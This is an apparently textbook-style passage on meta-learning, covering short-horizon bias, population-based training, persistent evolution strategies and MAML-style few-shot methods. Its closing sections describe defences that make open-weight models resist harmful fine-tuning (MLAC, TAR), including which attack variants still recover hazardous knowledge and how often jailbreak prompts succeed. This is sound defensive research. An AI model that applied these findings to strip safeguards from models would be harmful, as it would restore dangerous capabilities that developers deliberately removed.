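*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that an outer loop with a short horizon tends to choose learning rates that are much too low. The paper explained the effect with a noisy quadratic. The loss is a bowl, but at every step the learner receives the gradient of a bowl whose centre has been shifted by a random amount. This imitates training on small random batches.

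Take one coordinate θ with curvature h and its true minimum at 0, and let the random centre c have mean 0 and variance s². The gradient is h(θ − c), so an inner step with learning rate α gives (1 − αh)θ + αhc. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives a rule for the mean square of the coordinate, m:

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha h)^2\, m_t + \alpha^2 h^2 s^2$$

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds new noise. As long as αh is below 1, a higher learning rate increases both effects. The expected loss is ½hm summed over the coordinates, plus a constant that does not depend on the learning rate.

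The next example is a bowl with one steep and one flat direction. The steep coordinate has h = 1, s² = 1 and an initial m = 1. The flat coordinate has h = 0.01, no noise and an initial m = 100, so it begins far from its minimum. Each contributes 0.5 to the initial loss.

| Inner steps | Learning rate | Loss, steep direction | Loss, flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
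| 10 | 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.490 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.452 | 0.619 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.335 | 0.361 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.234 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, noise keeps the loss in the steep direction from falling below 0.167. A rate of 0.1 lowers that limit to 0.026, and most of the improvement comes within 10 steps. But the learner moves only a fifth as fast along the flat direction, so the higher rate does better from step 46 on.

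An outer loop with a horizon of 10 steps would therefore choose 0.1, and taking more outer steps would not help. Over any 10 steps, the higher rate gains at most 0.038 in the flat direction and loses at least 0.08 in the steep one. If the outer loop chose again between the two rates every 10 steps, it would choose 0.1 all 20 times and finish with a loss of 0.361.

A learner that takes 190 steps at a rate of 0.5 and then 10 at 0.1 reaches a loss of 0.116, half that of the better constant rate. Lowering the rate gives a quick gain at any time, so it is best left until the end, after the learner has covered the distance in the flat direction. Hand-made schedules often start with a high rate and reduce it later in the same way.

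### Why the bias needs noise and uneven curvature

Without noise in the steep direction, this example has no conflict. The rate of 0.5 is then better after 10 steps, by 0.45 to 0.55, and is still better after 200.

There is also no conflict with noise if every direction has the same curvature and the same noise, because the rule for m is then the same in all of them. A lower m now always gives a lower m at the next step, whatever the learning rate, so reducing the loss immediately does not make it worse later. Wu and colleagues proved that the greedy learning rate, which minimises the loss after a single step, is then optimal for every horizon. This rate is m/(h(m + s²)). With h, s² and the initial m all equal to 1, the greedy rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and m falls through the same values, so the greedy outer loop finds a sensible decay schedule without looking beyond the next step.

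The result for noise-free training holds when the outer loop chooses the learning rate and momentum together. The greedy choice then reproduces conjugate gradient, which reaches the lowest loss available to any gradient-based method at each step of a quadratic problem. If the outer loop chooses only the learning rate, the greedy choice can still be short-sighted.

For example, take curvatures of 1 and 0.25 and a starting point of (1, 4), where the loss is 2.5. The greedy rate is 1.6 at both of the first two steps, and the loss falls to 0.9 and then to 0.324. A rate of 1 followed by a rate of 4 gives a higher loss after the first step, 1.125, but reaches exactly 0 after the second. *Adaptive Gradient Geometry with Memory* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing the direction of each step. An optimiser that plans only a short way ahead can choose badly over a long run, even if it has an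 exact model of how its state will change.

Ordinary network training has noisy gradients and very uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues suggested that larger batches could reduce the noise, and that preconditioning, which scales steps differently in different directions, could even out the curvature. They left open whether existing optimisers could do this well enough to make a short horizon safe.

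### How large the bias was in the original experiments

Wu and colleagues first measured the bias on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions. They compared a greedy schedule for the learning rate and momentum with a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250, and with the best constant settings.

| Settings | Final expected loss |
|---|---|
| Optimised for step 250 | 4.25 |
| Best constant learning rate and momentum | 42.19 |
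| Greedy, adjusted at every step | 63.86 |

The greedy schedule did worse than no adjustment. It reduced the learning rate and momentum very early, which quickly lowered the loss in the steepest directions but made progress in the flat directions too slow. The long-horizon schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steep directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment without noise, the greedy and long-horizon schedules matched.

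They then trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits many times from the same warm start, taking one outer step per run. The outer loop adjusted the initial learning rate and how quickly it decayed. With a horizon of 100 steps, it set a decay exponent more than 100 times as large as with a horizon of 20,000. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule from the 100-step horizon gave a training loss more than 1,000 times higher. Classification errors differed less, but even a horizon of 1,000 steps gave noticeably worse test results than the longer ones.

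In another experiment, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate and momentum while the network trained, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It made 100 adjustments after every 10 inner steps, each based on a horizon of five steps. Whatever the initial settings, the learning rate soon fell to a very small value and training became very slow. Wu and colleagues also tried a single batch for all five steps, which removed the noise from the outer loop's calculation but not from the training. The learning rates then became so large that training was unstable. An outer loop evidently has to take the noise into account and use a long enough horizon.

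These networks were small, and Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop more computation than would be practical in normal use. They wanted to be sure that it had optimised its objective properly, so that they could attribute any failure to the objective. They also warned that a weak outer loop can hide the bias by getting stuck at settings that happen to work, and that a better outer loop would then make the results worse.

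### The same bias in population-based training

PBT has the same bias toward low learning rates. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) used it to set the learning rate of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Cutting the learning rate raises accuracy immediately, so learners with lower rates kept ranking highest, and PBT reduced the rate from the start. Its schedules led to an average test accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

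Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, tested how much the interval contributes. They trained simulated robots using population-based training (PBT) with populations of 32 learners and an interval of a million environment steps. Their baseline was random search, in which 32 learners keep their initial hyperparameters throughout, which is equivalent to PBT with an infinite interval. In a walking task, PBT scored 3,822 points after 50 million steps, and random search scored 3,309. After a billion steps, PBT had reached only 3,870 and random search 7,005. By then, PBT trailed random search on four of the five tasks.

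Longer intervals helped, but the best length depended on the robot. Among intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, 50 million worked best for a humanoid robot and 25 million for a robot called HalfCheetah. Most of the longer intervals also beat random search, which has no outer steps, so infrequent outer steps were usually better than none.

A short interval can do lasting harm even when the outer loop cannot lower the learning rate. Doulazmi and colleagues also ran PBT with the same fixed hyperparameters for every learner, so the outer loop only copied the weights of successful learners. PBT still fell behind independent learners on some tasks because frequent copying had filled the population with near-duplicates, which then got stuck at the same mediocre solution.

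The remedy divides the population into four groups with different intervals. The short-interval groups adapt quickly, and the long-interval groups show whether those quick gains last. A learner from a longer-interval group can completely replace a short-interval learner that it outperforms. Only weights are copied from shorter-interval groups to longer-interval ones, so that short-sighted hyperparameters don't spread. This version reached 9,545 points in the walking task.

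Dalibard and Jaderberg kept the short interval but changed the score. In part of the population, a learner's score depends on how fast its weights improve when training continues with the hyperparameters of another group. They assumed that if two networks perform equally well under similar hyperparameters, the one that is improving faster will end up performing better. On ImageNet, the new score raised accuracy to 76.5%, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. Doulazmi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, and prefer to wait and measure long-term performance.

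Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, begin with a short interval. When progress stalls, the program restarts with a longer one. Half of the population keeps its old weights, shrunk and mixed with noise, and the other half starts with new weights. On average across eight tasks, the method matched or beat five other versions of PBT without using more computation. Engineers also don't have to find a good interval by trial and error.

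### Persistent evolution strategies

For learned optimisers, the usual fix keeps the short interval but makes each outer step count the effects of earlier segments. The two-direction example shows what truncation leaves out. At a constant learning rate of 0.3, the derivative of the loss after 200 steps with respect to the rate is about −0.26, so a slightly higher rate would lower the loss. The steep direction contributes +0.35, because a higher rate adds noise there, and the flat direction contributes −0.60, because a higher rate speeds up progress there.

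The noise in the steep direction depends almost entirely on the last few steps, because older noise soon decays, while progress in the flat direction builds up evenly over the whole run. If the outer loop uses only the last 10 of the 200 steps, it includes nearly all of the harm from the noise but only a twentieth of the benefit from the progress. The resulting derivative is about +0.32, which has the wrong sign.

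Ordinary evolution strategies (ES) have the same problem when they work on segments. At the beginning of each segment, all the perturbed learners start from one shared state, so their results reflect only what the perturbation did within that segment. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* removes this bias with two changes. Each learner continues from its own state, and the program keeps a running sum of all the perturbations that the learner has received. The method, PES for short, works as follows:

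```
start N pairs of learners, each pair with a running sum ξ = 0
for each segment of K inner steps:
    for each pair:
        draw a random vector ε
        train one learner for K steps with φ + σε
        train the other for K steps with φ − σε
        ξ ← ξ + ε
    estimate the meta-gradient and take an outer step
at the end of the run, reset all learners and sums
```

If L<sub>k</sub><sup>+</sup> and L<sub>k</sub><sup>−</sup> are the losses of the two learners over segment k, the estimate after that segment is

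$$\hat{g}_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(L_k^{+(i)} - L_k^{-(i)}\big)\,\xi_k^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j^{(i)}$$

We can see why the running sum works by giving each segment its own copy of the meta-parameters, φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on. The full meta-gradient is the sum of every copy's effect on every loss. Multiplying the difference in losses by ε<sub>j</sub> estimates the effect of φ<sub>j</sub>, since the perturbations in the other segments are independent and average out. The loss in segment k can depend only on φ<sub>1</sub> to φ<sub>k</sub>, so multiplying by ε<sub>1</sub> + … + ε<sub>k</sub> includes every effect exactly once. Ordinary ES on segments multiplies by ε<sub>k</sub> alone, which leaves out the effect of φ in earlier segments.

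The running sum adds variance to the gradient estimate. After k segments, each entry of ξ has variance k, so the program multiplies later losses by larger and larger random numbers. Whether this outweighs the benefit of drawing many separate perturbations depends on how the segments are related. With 1,000 meta-parameters, one pair of learners and the whole run as a single segment, the variance is 1,001 times the squared length of the true gradient, as for ordinary ES. If the run is instead divided into 100 segments, and φ affects only the loss of the segment in which it is used, the variance rises to 50,600 times the squared length when the effects in different segments are unrelated, but falls to 506 times when they are identical.

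Real problems lie in between. In a test with a small language model and a text of 10,000 characters, the variance first fell as the number of segments grew, then rose in proportion to that number. If the loss is differentiable, backpropagation through the latest segment can replace part of the random estimate. In the same test, this reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100.

PES is unbiased in a limited sense. Like ordinary ES, it estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which matches the exact gradient if the loss is quadratic. The proof also assumes that φ stays fixed for the whole run. In practice φ changes after every segment, so a learner's current state partly reflects outdated meta-parameters. Small outer steps limit the resulting error. Forward-mode differentiation has the same weakness when the outer loop updates φ during a run.

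One of the paper's experiments repeated the MNIST test of Wu and colleagues with runs of 5,000 steps, split into segments of 10 or 100 steps. Ordinary ES on these segments settled on a poor schedule, while PES found the right one. PES also worked when the outer objective was validation accuracy, which has no useful derivative. Another experiment trained a learned optimiser on runs of 1,000 steps with segments of 4 steps, which allowed 250 outer steps per run instead of one. PES reached lower losses than ordinary ES on the same segments, and its results varied less with the learned optimiser's starting point.

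### Sampled and gradually lengthened horizons

PES removes the bias within a run but not the bias from using runs that are too short. An optimiser trained on runs of 2,000 steps is never trained on later steps, such as step 50,000. If every training run were 50,000 steps long, meta-training would be slow, and early versions of the optimiser would often diverge before the end. Developers therefore vary the length of the runs. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to do this.

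One draws the length N of each run at random, with probability density

$$p(N) = \frac{1}{N \log(N_{\max}/N_{\min})}$$

Run lengths are distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a run is as likely to last between 100 and 200 steps as between 1,000 and 2,000. Celo2 uses limits of 100 and 2,000 steps, so half of its runs are shorter than about 450 steps, and the average is about 630.

The other method lengthens the runs on a fixed schedule. Runs start at N<sub>init</sub> steps and grow by a fixed amount each time a set number of runs has finished, up to a maximum. For example, if runs start at 100 steps and grow by 100 after every 1,000 runs, they reach 2,000 steps after 19,000 runs. By then the optimiser should be able to handle the early part of training without diverging.

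Both methods spend a lot of computation on early training because every run starts from scratch. With Celo2's limits, the first 100 steps account for about 16% of all inner steps, roughly the same share as steps 1,001 to 2,000, which make up half of the longest run. Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on a stage that the optimiser learns early and neglects the later stage where it fails, so they restart some runs from a saved intermediate state.

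Simply raising the maximum length is risky. A small error in one update changes the starting point of every later update, so errors accumulate over a long run. If the learner diverges, the meta-gradients can be huge and can distort the outer optimiser's running averages even after the loss has recovered. Developers therefore tend to choose conservative limits.

Learned optimisers can nevertheless work far beyond the lengths they trained on. Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2 to train an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest training run, and it beat both VeLO and a tuned version of Adam. However, Celo2 does not learn a learning-rate schedule. The user chooses the peak rate, and the rate then follows a standard decay curve. The outer loop therefore does not set the learning rate, the quantity that short-horizon bias distorts most, which probably explains part of the success.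 Moudgil and colleagues say their previous optimiser did worse on large tasks because it learned the schedule as well.

The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) adapts its memory to the length of the run. It trained in stretches of 160 steps, with six slots of past gradients covering 63 steps in total. For a longer run, it uses enough slots to cover the whole run, with a scaling factor of 2. If each slot spans twice as many steps as the one before, as the figure of 63 suggests, 14 slots are enough for a run of 10,000 steps.

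A learning rule can also take the length of the run as an input. Jackson and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning rule the total number of training steps and the fraction already used, so that it could explore early and explore less near the end. When they trained the rule with truncated meta-gradients, it did not use this information, because an outer loop that optimizes over a short segment does not favour giving up reward now for a better result at the end of a lifetime. When they used ES with a horizon of the whole lifetime, the rule learned to change its behaviour during training, and it also worked for training lengths that were not used in meta-training.

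### When a short horizon is correct

Some learners take only a few inner steps. In few-shot learning, a network adjusts its parameters once or a few times on a handful of examples of a new task and is then used. A horizon of a few steps covers the learner's entire lifetime, so the outer loop measures exactly the performance the user cares about. Wu and colleagues say that short-horizon bias is by definition not an issue here. In the two-direction example, a learning rate of 0.1 is better than 0.5 for a learner that stops after 10 steps.

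The exemption ends if the learner trains for longer than the outer loop optimised for. Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, studied this with linear networks, which are simple enough for the outer loop to optimise over a long stretch of learning. They looked for good starting parameters for five tasks, each requiring the network to tell two handwritten digits apart. Standard MAML optimises the starting parameters for the loss after one inner step, while their multi-step version also included the losses after later steps.

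A horizon of a few steps even improved the loss after the first step. Longer horizons made that first loss worse but improved later learning, and one-step MAML could end up performing much worse than longer-horizon training. A starting point chosen for one step of learning may therefore be a poor choice for much longer fine-tuning.

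## Many tasks: learning to adapt from a few examples

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples. Ordinary training does badly at this, because a network that starts from random parameters can fit five photographs perfectly and still misclassify a sixth. Multi-task meta-learning became a popular remedy in the late 2010s.

### How researchers set up a few-shot problem

In an N-way K-shot problem, the learner receives K labelled examples from each of N classes and then classifies new examples from the same classes. A 5-way 1-shot problem provides five labelled examples, and random guessing is right 20% of the time. The inner loop trains on the labelled examples, called the support set, and the outer loss is computed on the new examples, called the query set. *Meta-Learning Neural Procedural Biases* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the two sets to have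 no examples in common, so memorising the support set does not lower the outer loss.

Most early experiments used two image collections. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. MiniImageNet contains photographs from 100 classes, 64 of them for meta-training and the rest for validation and meta-testing. To make a 5-way task, a program picks five classes at random and then picks images from each. The 64 training classes give about 7.6 million sets of five, so the same set rarely appears twice during meta-training.

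The program also shuffles the labels. The network's first output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. With fixed labels, a network could learn all the training classes during meta-training and ignore the support set, and it would then be unable to classify examples from new classes.

In meta-testing, φ stays fixed. A new learner trains on the support set of each test task, and the final score is the average accuracy on the query sets. Researchers also set some tasks aside for validation. Hoppmann and Scholz note that an individual few-shot task then needs no validation set of its own.

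### MAML step by step

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept plain gradient descent as the inner loop and let the outer loop choose only the starting parameters. In MAML, φ therefore has exactly as many entries as the network has parameters. With one inner step per task, an outer step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks.
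2. For each task, copy φ into a new learner and take one step on the support loss S, which gives θ′ = φ − α∇S(φ).
3. Compute the query loss Q at θ′.
4. Add up the gradients of the query losses with respect to φ, and move φ a small distance in the opposite direction.
5. Discard the learners and keep φ.

The gradient in the fourth step takes into account that φ affects the query loss through the inner step. By the chain rule,

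$$\nabla_\phi\, Q\big(\phi - \alpha\nabla S(\phi)\big) = \big(I - \alpha H_S(\phi)\big)\,\nabla Q(\theta') = \nabla Q(\theta') - \alpha H_S(\phi)\,\nabla Q(\theta')$$

where H<sub>S</sub> is the Hessian of the support loss. The first term on the right is the gradient of the query loss at the adapted parameters. The second-order term is there because moving φ also changes the support gradient, and so changes the inner step itself. Each further inner step multiplies the gradient by another matrix of the form I − αH, as in the general formula for meta-gradients.

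*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) used a typical configuration for MiniImageNet, with four tasks per outer step, five inner steps per learner and 30,000 outer steps of meta-training. The interval, horizon and lifetime were all five steps, and the run trained 120,000 learners over 600,000 inner steps. Finn and colleagues also used five inner steps, but 60,000 outer steps. In both, learners took ten steps at meta-testing.

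Every learner restarts from φ, which discards only five steps of learning, because learners will also start from φ on new tasks later. If a learner kept its parameters between tasks, its query loss would partly measure what it had learned on earlier tasks, and the outer loop would no longer be optimising five steps of learning from φ. The old output layer would also hinder learning, because its outputs would now stand for different classes.

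### What first-order MAML and Reptile leave out

First-order MAML drops the second-order term. It takes the gradient of the query loss at θ′ and applies it to φ as if I − αH were I, so it doesn't have to differentiate through the inner loop.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, went further with a method called Reptile, which has no query set and no outer gradient. It trains a learner on one task for k steps and then moves φ part of the way towards the result:

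$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \epsilon\,(\theta_k - \phi)$$

With k = 1 this is ordinary joint training, which minimises the average loss over all tasks before any adaptation. With more steps, the methods differ.

For example, let task A have the loss 2θ², a steep bowl with its minimum at 0, and task B the loss ½(θ − 1)², a flatter bowl with its minimum at 1. Each task uses the same loss for support and query, and α is 0.2. One inner step covers 80% of the distance to the minimum on task A but only 20% on task B.

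| Method | Starting point φ | Total loss at φ | Total loss after one inner step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.208 |
| Reptile, k = 2 | 0.27 | 0.413 | 0.175 |
| First-order MAML | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 1.300 | 0.064 |

Joint training stays near the minimum of the steep bowl, where an error raises the loss most. MAML starts close to the minimum of task B, because the inner step can quickly correct a bad start on task A. Its loss is more than three times that of joint training before the inner step, and less than a third of it afterwards. First-order MAML ignores part of this effect and ends up between the two. As k grows, Reptile's starting point also approaches 0.5, halfway between the two solutions. This fits an informal argument by Nichol and colleagues that Reptile finds a point close to the solutions of all the tasks.

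Their more careful argument compares the methods at small learning rates. Let g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub> be the gradients at φ for two batches of data from the same task, with Hessians H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub>. MAML and first-order MAML take an inner step on batch 1 and use batch 2 as the query set, while Reptile takes an inner step on each. Ignoring terms in α² and above, the outer gradients are:

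| Method | Outer gradient |
|---|---|
| MAML | g<sub>2</sub> − αH<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub> − αH<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub> |
| First-order MAML | g<sub>2</sub> − αH<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub> |
| Reptile, k = 2 | g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> − αH<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub> |

The plain gradients move φ towards the joint-training solution. The sum H<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub> + H<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub> is the derivative of the inner product g<sub>1</sub>·g<sub>2</sub>, so subtracting it from the outer gradient moves φ to where the two gradients are better aligned. A step on one batch then also lowers the loss on the other, which few-shot learning needs. H<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub> are equal when averaged over random batches, so relative to the joint-training part, first-order MAML has half of MAML's alignment effect and Reptile has a quarter.

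The loss of information often matters little. On 5-way MiniImageNet with one example per class, Finn and colleagues measured 48.70% accuracy for MAML and 48.07% for the first-order version, which was about a third faster to compute. With five examples per class, the figures were 63.11% and 63.15%. They suggested that common networks are close to linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives small. The gap was larger on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, where the first-order version reached 89.4% when Nichol and colleagues ran it, compared with 95.8% for MAML.

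First-order MAML also depends on keeping the query set separate from the examples used in the inner steps. On Omniglot, its accuracy dropped when the last batch, which supplies the outer gradient, contained examples from earlier steps. Reptile did not have this problem. It reached 49.97% and 65.99% on the two MiniImageNet tests, slightly above MAML, but such a small difference is hard to interpret because some of these evaluations let the network process all the query images together, and a normalisation layer then shares information between them. Without this sharing, Reptile's scores fell to 47.07% and 62.74%.

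### Fast learning or good features

MAML has a clear advantage when tasks contradict each other. Finn and colleagues trained networks to fit sine waves with random heights and phases, then tested them on new waves with five known points each. A network pretrained on all the waves at once learns roughly their average, which gives little information about any particular wave. After one gradient step on a new wave, the pretrained network's mean squared error was 2.41, compared with 0.67 for MAML. Ten steps reduced the errors to 2.19 and 0.35. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to run either forwards or backwards, depending on the task. MAML's average return rose from −51 to 293 after one gradient step.

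Raghu and colleagues asked whether the outer loop in image classification finds parameters that can change quickly and usefully, as the name "learning to learn" suggests, or whether φ already contains features that work for every task. They trained networks with MAML and then froze the body of the network (every layer except the last) during meta-testing. Accuracy hardly changed. The body's activations were also nearly the same before and after the inner loop, with similarity scores above 0.9 out of 1, whereas the last layer scored below 0.5. The last layer has to change because the labels are different in every task.

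They then built two simpler methods. ANIL, for "almost no inner loop", adapts only the last layer during both meta-training and meta-testing. NIL, for "no inner loop", starts from a network trained with ANIL and removes its last layer. NIL classifies a new image by comparing its features with those of the support images.

| Method | What adapts during meta-testing | MiniImageNet, 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot |
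|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All layers | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| MAML, body frozen afterwards | Last layer | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| ANIL | Last layer | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | Nothing | 48.0% | 62.2% |

On these problems, the outer loop mainly produces good features, and the inner loop does little more than match them to labels. ANIL also matched or beat MAML on three reinforcement-learning problems, including a version of the running robot. But the inner loop matters during meta-training. When Raghu and colleagues trained a network without a last layer or any inner adaptation, its accuracy fell to 38.3% with one example per class and 43.0% with five.

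### Pretraining as a rival

If MAML's success comes mostly from good features, ordinary pretraining may provide them with less computation. Finn and colleagues originally reported that a fine-tuning baseline scored 28.86% on 5-way 1-shot MiniImageNet, about 20 percentage points below MAML. But Wei-Yu Chen and others reimplemented many few-shot methods in 2019, and in their results on the same problem, which Raghu and colleagues cite, a simple baseline reached 48.24% and MAML reached 46.47%. Much of the original gap probably came from a weak baseline.

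Raghu and colleagues also have evidence on the other side. They trained one network with MAML and another as an ordinary classifier of all the training classes, then used the NIL method to compare their frozen features. With one example per class, the MAML features gave 48.4% accuracy and the ordinary features gave 39.7%. This shows that MAML's features are better when used without any adaptation, but the researchers did not test whether they would still be better after fine-tuning.

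Nichol and colleagues suggest that ordinary training is hard to beat because stochastic gradient descent takes successive steps on different batches. Its updates therefore automatically include a term like H<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub>, which helps align the gradients of those batches. They expected joint training followed by fine-tuning to remain a strong baseline, and their first attempts to use Reptile for reinforcement learning failed to improve on joint training. Many later methods, including that of Raymond and colleagues, combined the two approaches by pretraining the body of the network before meta-learning began.

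### Overfitting and unfamiliar tasks

A few-shot system can overfit in both loops. The inner loop can fit the support set too closely, which the query loss discourages. The outer loop can fit the training tasks too closely, so φ suits their classes but not new ones. Drawing more tasks from the same 64 classes does not solve this, because the new tasks only recombine the same images. Finn and colleagues halved the number of filters in each layer of their MiniImageNet network to reduce overfitting. Nichol and colleagues still saw a large gap between training and testing error, and proposed studying whether regularisation would help.

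The held-out classes in these benchmarks come from the same collection as the training classes. Features learned from 64 kinds of photographed object are likely to be useful for other photographed objects, but less so for other kinds of image, such as medical scans. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* mainly covers such familiar cases and suggests repeating the analysis on more varied data.

A method called BOIL does the opposite of ANIL, adapting the body of the network in the inner loop and leaving the last layer alone. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL did better than both MAML and ANIL when the test data came from a different dataset. Reusing features thus seems to be enough when new tasks resemble the old ones, while larger changes seem to help when they don't. Nichol and colleagues expected methods like MAML to cope better with unfamiliar data than recurrent networks that adapt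 only through their internal activations, because gradient descent gives the learner a way to make those larger changes.

### Few-shot meta-learning in 2025 and 2026

Large pretrained models now do much of what few-shot meta-learning was designed for. Given a few examples in a prompt, a language model will often handle the next case correctly. The adaptation takes place in the network's activations, without any change to its parameters. In their 2026 survey, Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers used to engineer with special training schemes. They add that it is hard to tell whether these abilities amount to genuine meta-learning without precise definitions and measures.

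An explicit outer loop is still useful when data are scarce and the parameters themselves have to adapt. Hoppmann and Scholz list applications in robotics, in healthcare, where there may be few records for a disease or patient, and in control systems whose properties change over time. For general image and language tasks, however, a developer in 2026 would normally prompt or fine-tune a large pretrained model. AI safety researchers have also used the MAML arrangement to make fine-tuning fail.

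### Training models to resist harmful fine-tuning

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and fine-tune it. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. An outer loop can train the model to resist this attack by simulating it. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, and the outer step changes the original model so that this fine-tuning works less well. A second term in the outer loss rewards good performance on legitimate tasks, because otherwise the outer loop could lower its loss by making the model worse at everything.

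Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, developed the first version, called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). With T simulated steps, its update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi\Big(L_{\text{desired}}(\phi) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_t)\Big)$$

where θ<sub>t</sub> are the parameters after t steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning. The minus sign before the sum makes the outer loop raise the attacker's loss. At the same time, the outer loop improves the attacker's learning rate and output layer, so that the model trains against a competent opponent.

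The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. Every inner run used the same harmful task, so this experiment was single-task meta-learning. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because even an untrained network could otherwise learn to identify gender from ten examples.

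After 50,000 outer steps, the team attacked the model, searching over learning rates, batch sizes, frozen layers and numbers of steps. With an inner loop of 16 steps, the model was hardly a better starting point for learning the harmful task than a network with random parameters, even in attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method that corresponds to T = 0 gave no noticeable protection. The simulated fine-tuning was therefore essential, at least for this small model and one pair of tasks.

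### Tamper resistance in a larger model

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The method, TAR, first adds an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard scrambles the model's internal activations on text about the subject. The outer loop then makes the safeguard harder to remove. Each simulated attack takes 64 fine-tuning steps, and the attacks use several data sources, which makes this multi-task meta-learning. The outer loop ran for 750 steps for hazardous knowledge and 100 for refusal of harmful requests.

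Differentiating through 64 steps of such a large model would take a lot of computation, so TAR uses an approximation like first-order MAML. It computes gradients at points along the simulated attack and applies them to the original parameters. Using many points from each attack, for example one every four steps, saves more computation.

The choice of outer loss made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues used the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, as in MLAC, the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few inner steps but was low again at later ones. They then used the entropy of the model's predictions instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. By the end of training, the attacker's loss stayed high at all 64 inner steps. For refusals, the outer loss instead rewarded a model that still favored refusals after the attack.

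The main evaluation used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and random guessing would score 25%. The researchers tried 26 attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the others. Most attacks lasted 500 steps. The table gives average accuracies.

| Subject | Original model | Four other safeguards, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original model and TAR |
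|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3–66.0% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3–47.5% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3–42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR kept attackers' scores much closer to chance than the other safeguards did, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology-safeguarded model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% but raised its hazardous biology score by only two points. The results for refusals were weaker. After five kinds of attack, prompts designed to get round the safeguards succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model, and the quality of ordinary conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

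Like few-shot learners, TAR also had trouble with unfamiliar tasks. It was less reliable against attacks that used learning rates outside its training range or fine-tuned only a small set of parameters. One attack trained on harmless data first and hazardous data second. It recovered 58.7% accuracy on the biology questions when the simulated attacks did not include this sequence, but only 29.7% when they did. Developers can therefore repair a weakness this way, but only if they anticipate the attack.

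### Longer and different attacks

In few-shot learning, the horizon can be matched to the learner's lifetime, but a defender cannot do this because the attacker decides how long to train. Tamirisa and colleagues compared inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer ones gave stronger and longer-lasting protection. With the 64-step loop, resistance was steady for about 500 steps of real fine-tuning, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the training data.

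An early version of the experiment missed this variation because a software bug made the test attacks reuse data orders from the simulated attacks. The tests were therefore too similar to the training. Outside researchers led by Xiangyu Qi found that the results changed with the data order, and the team then traced the bug and corrected its results.

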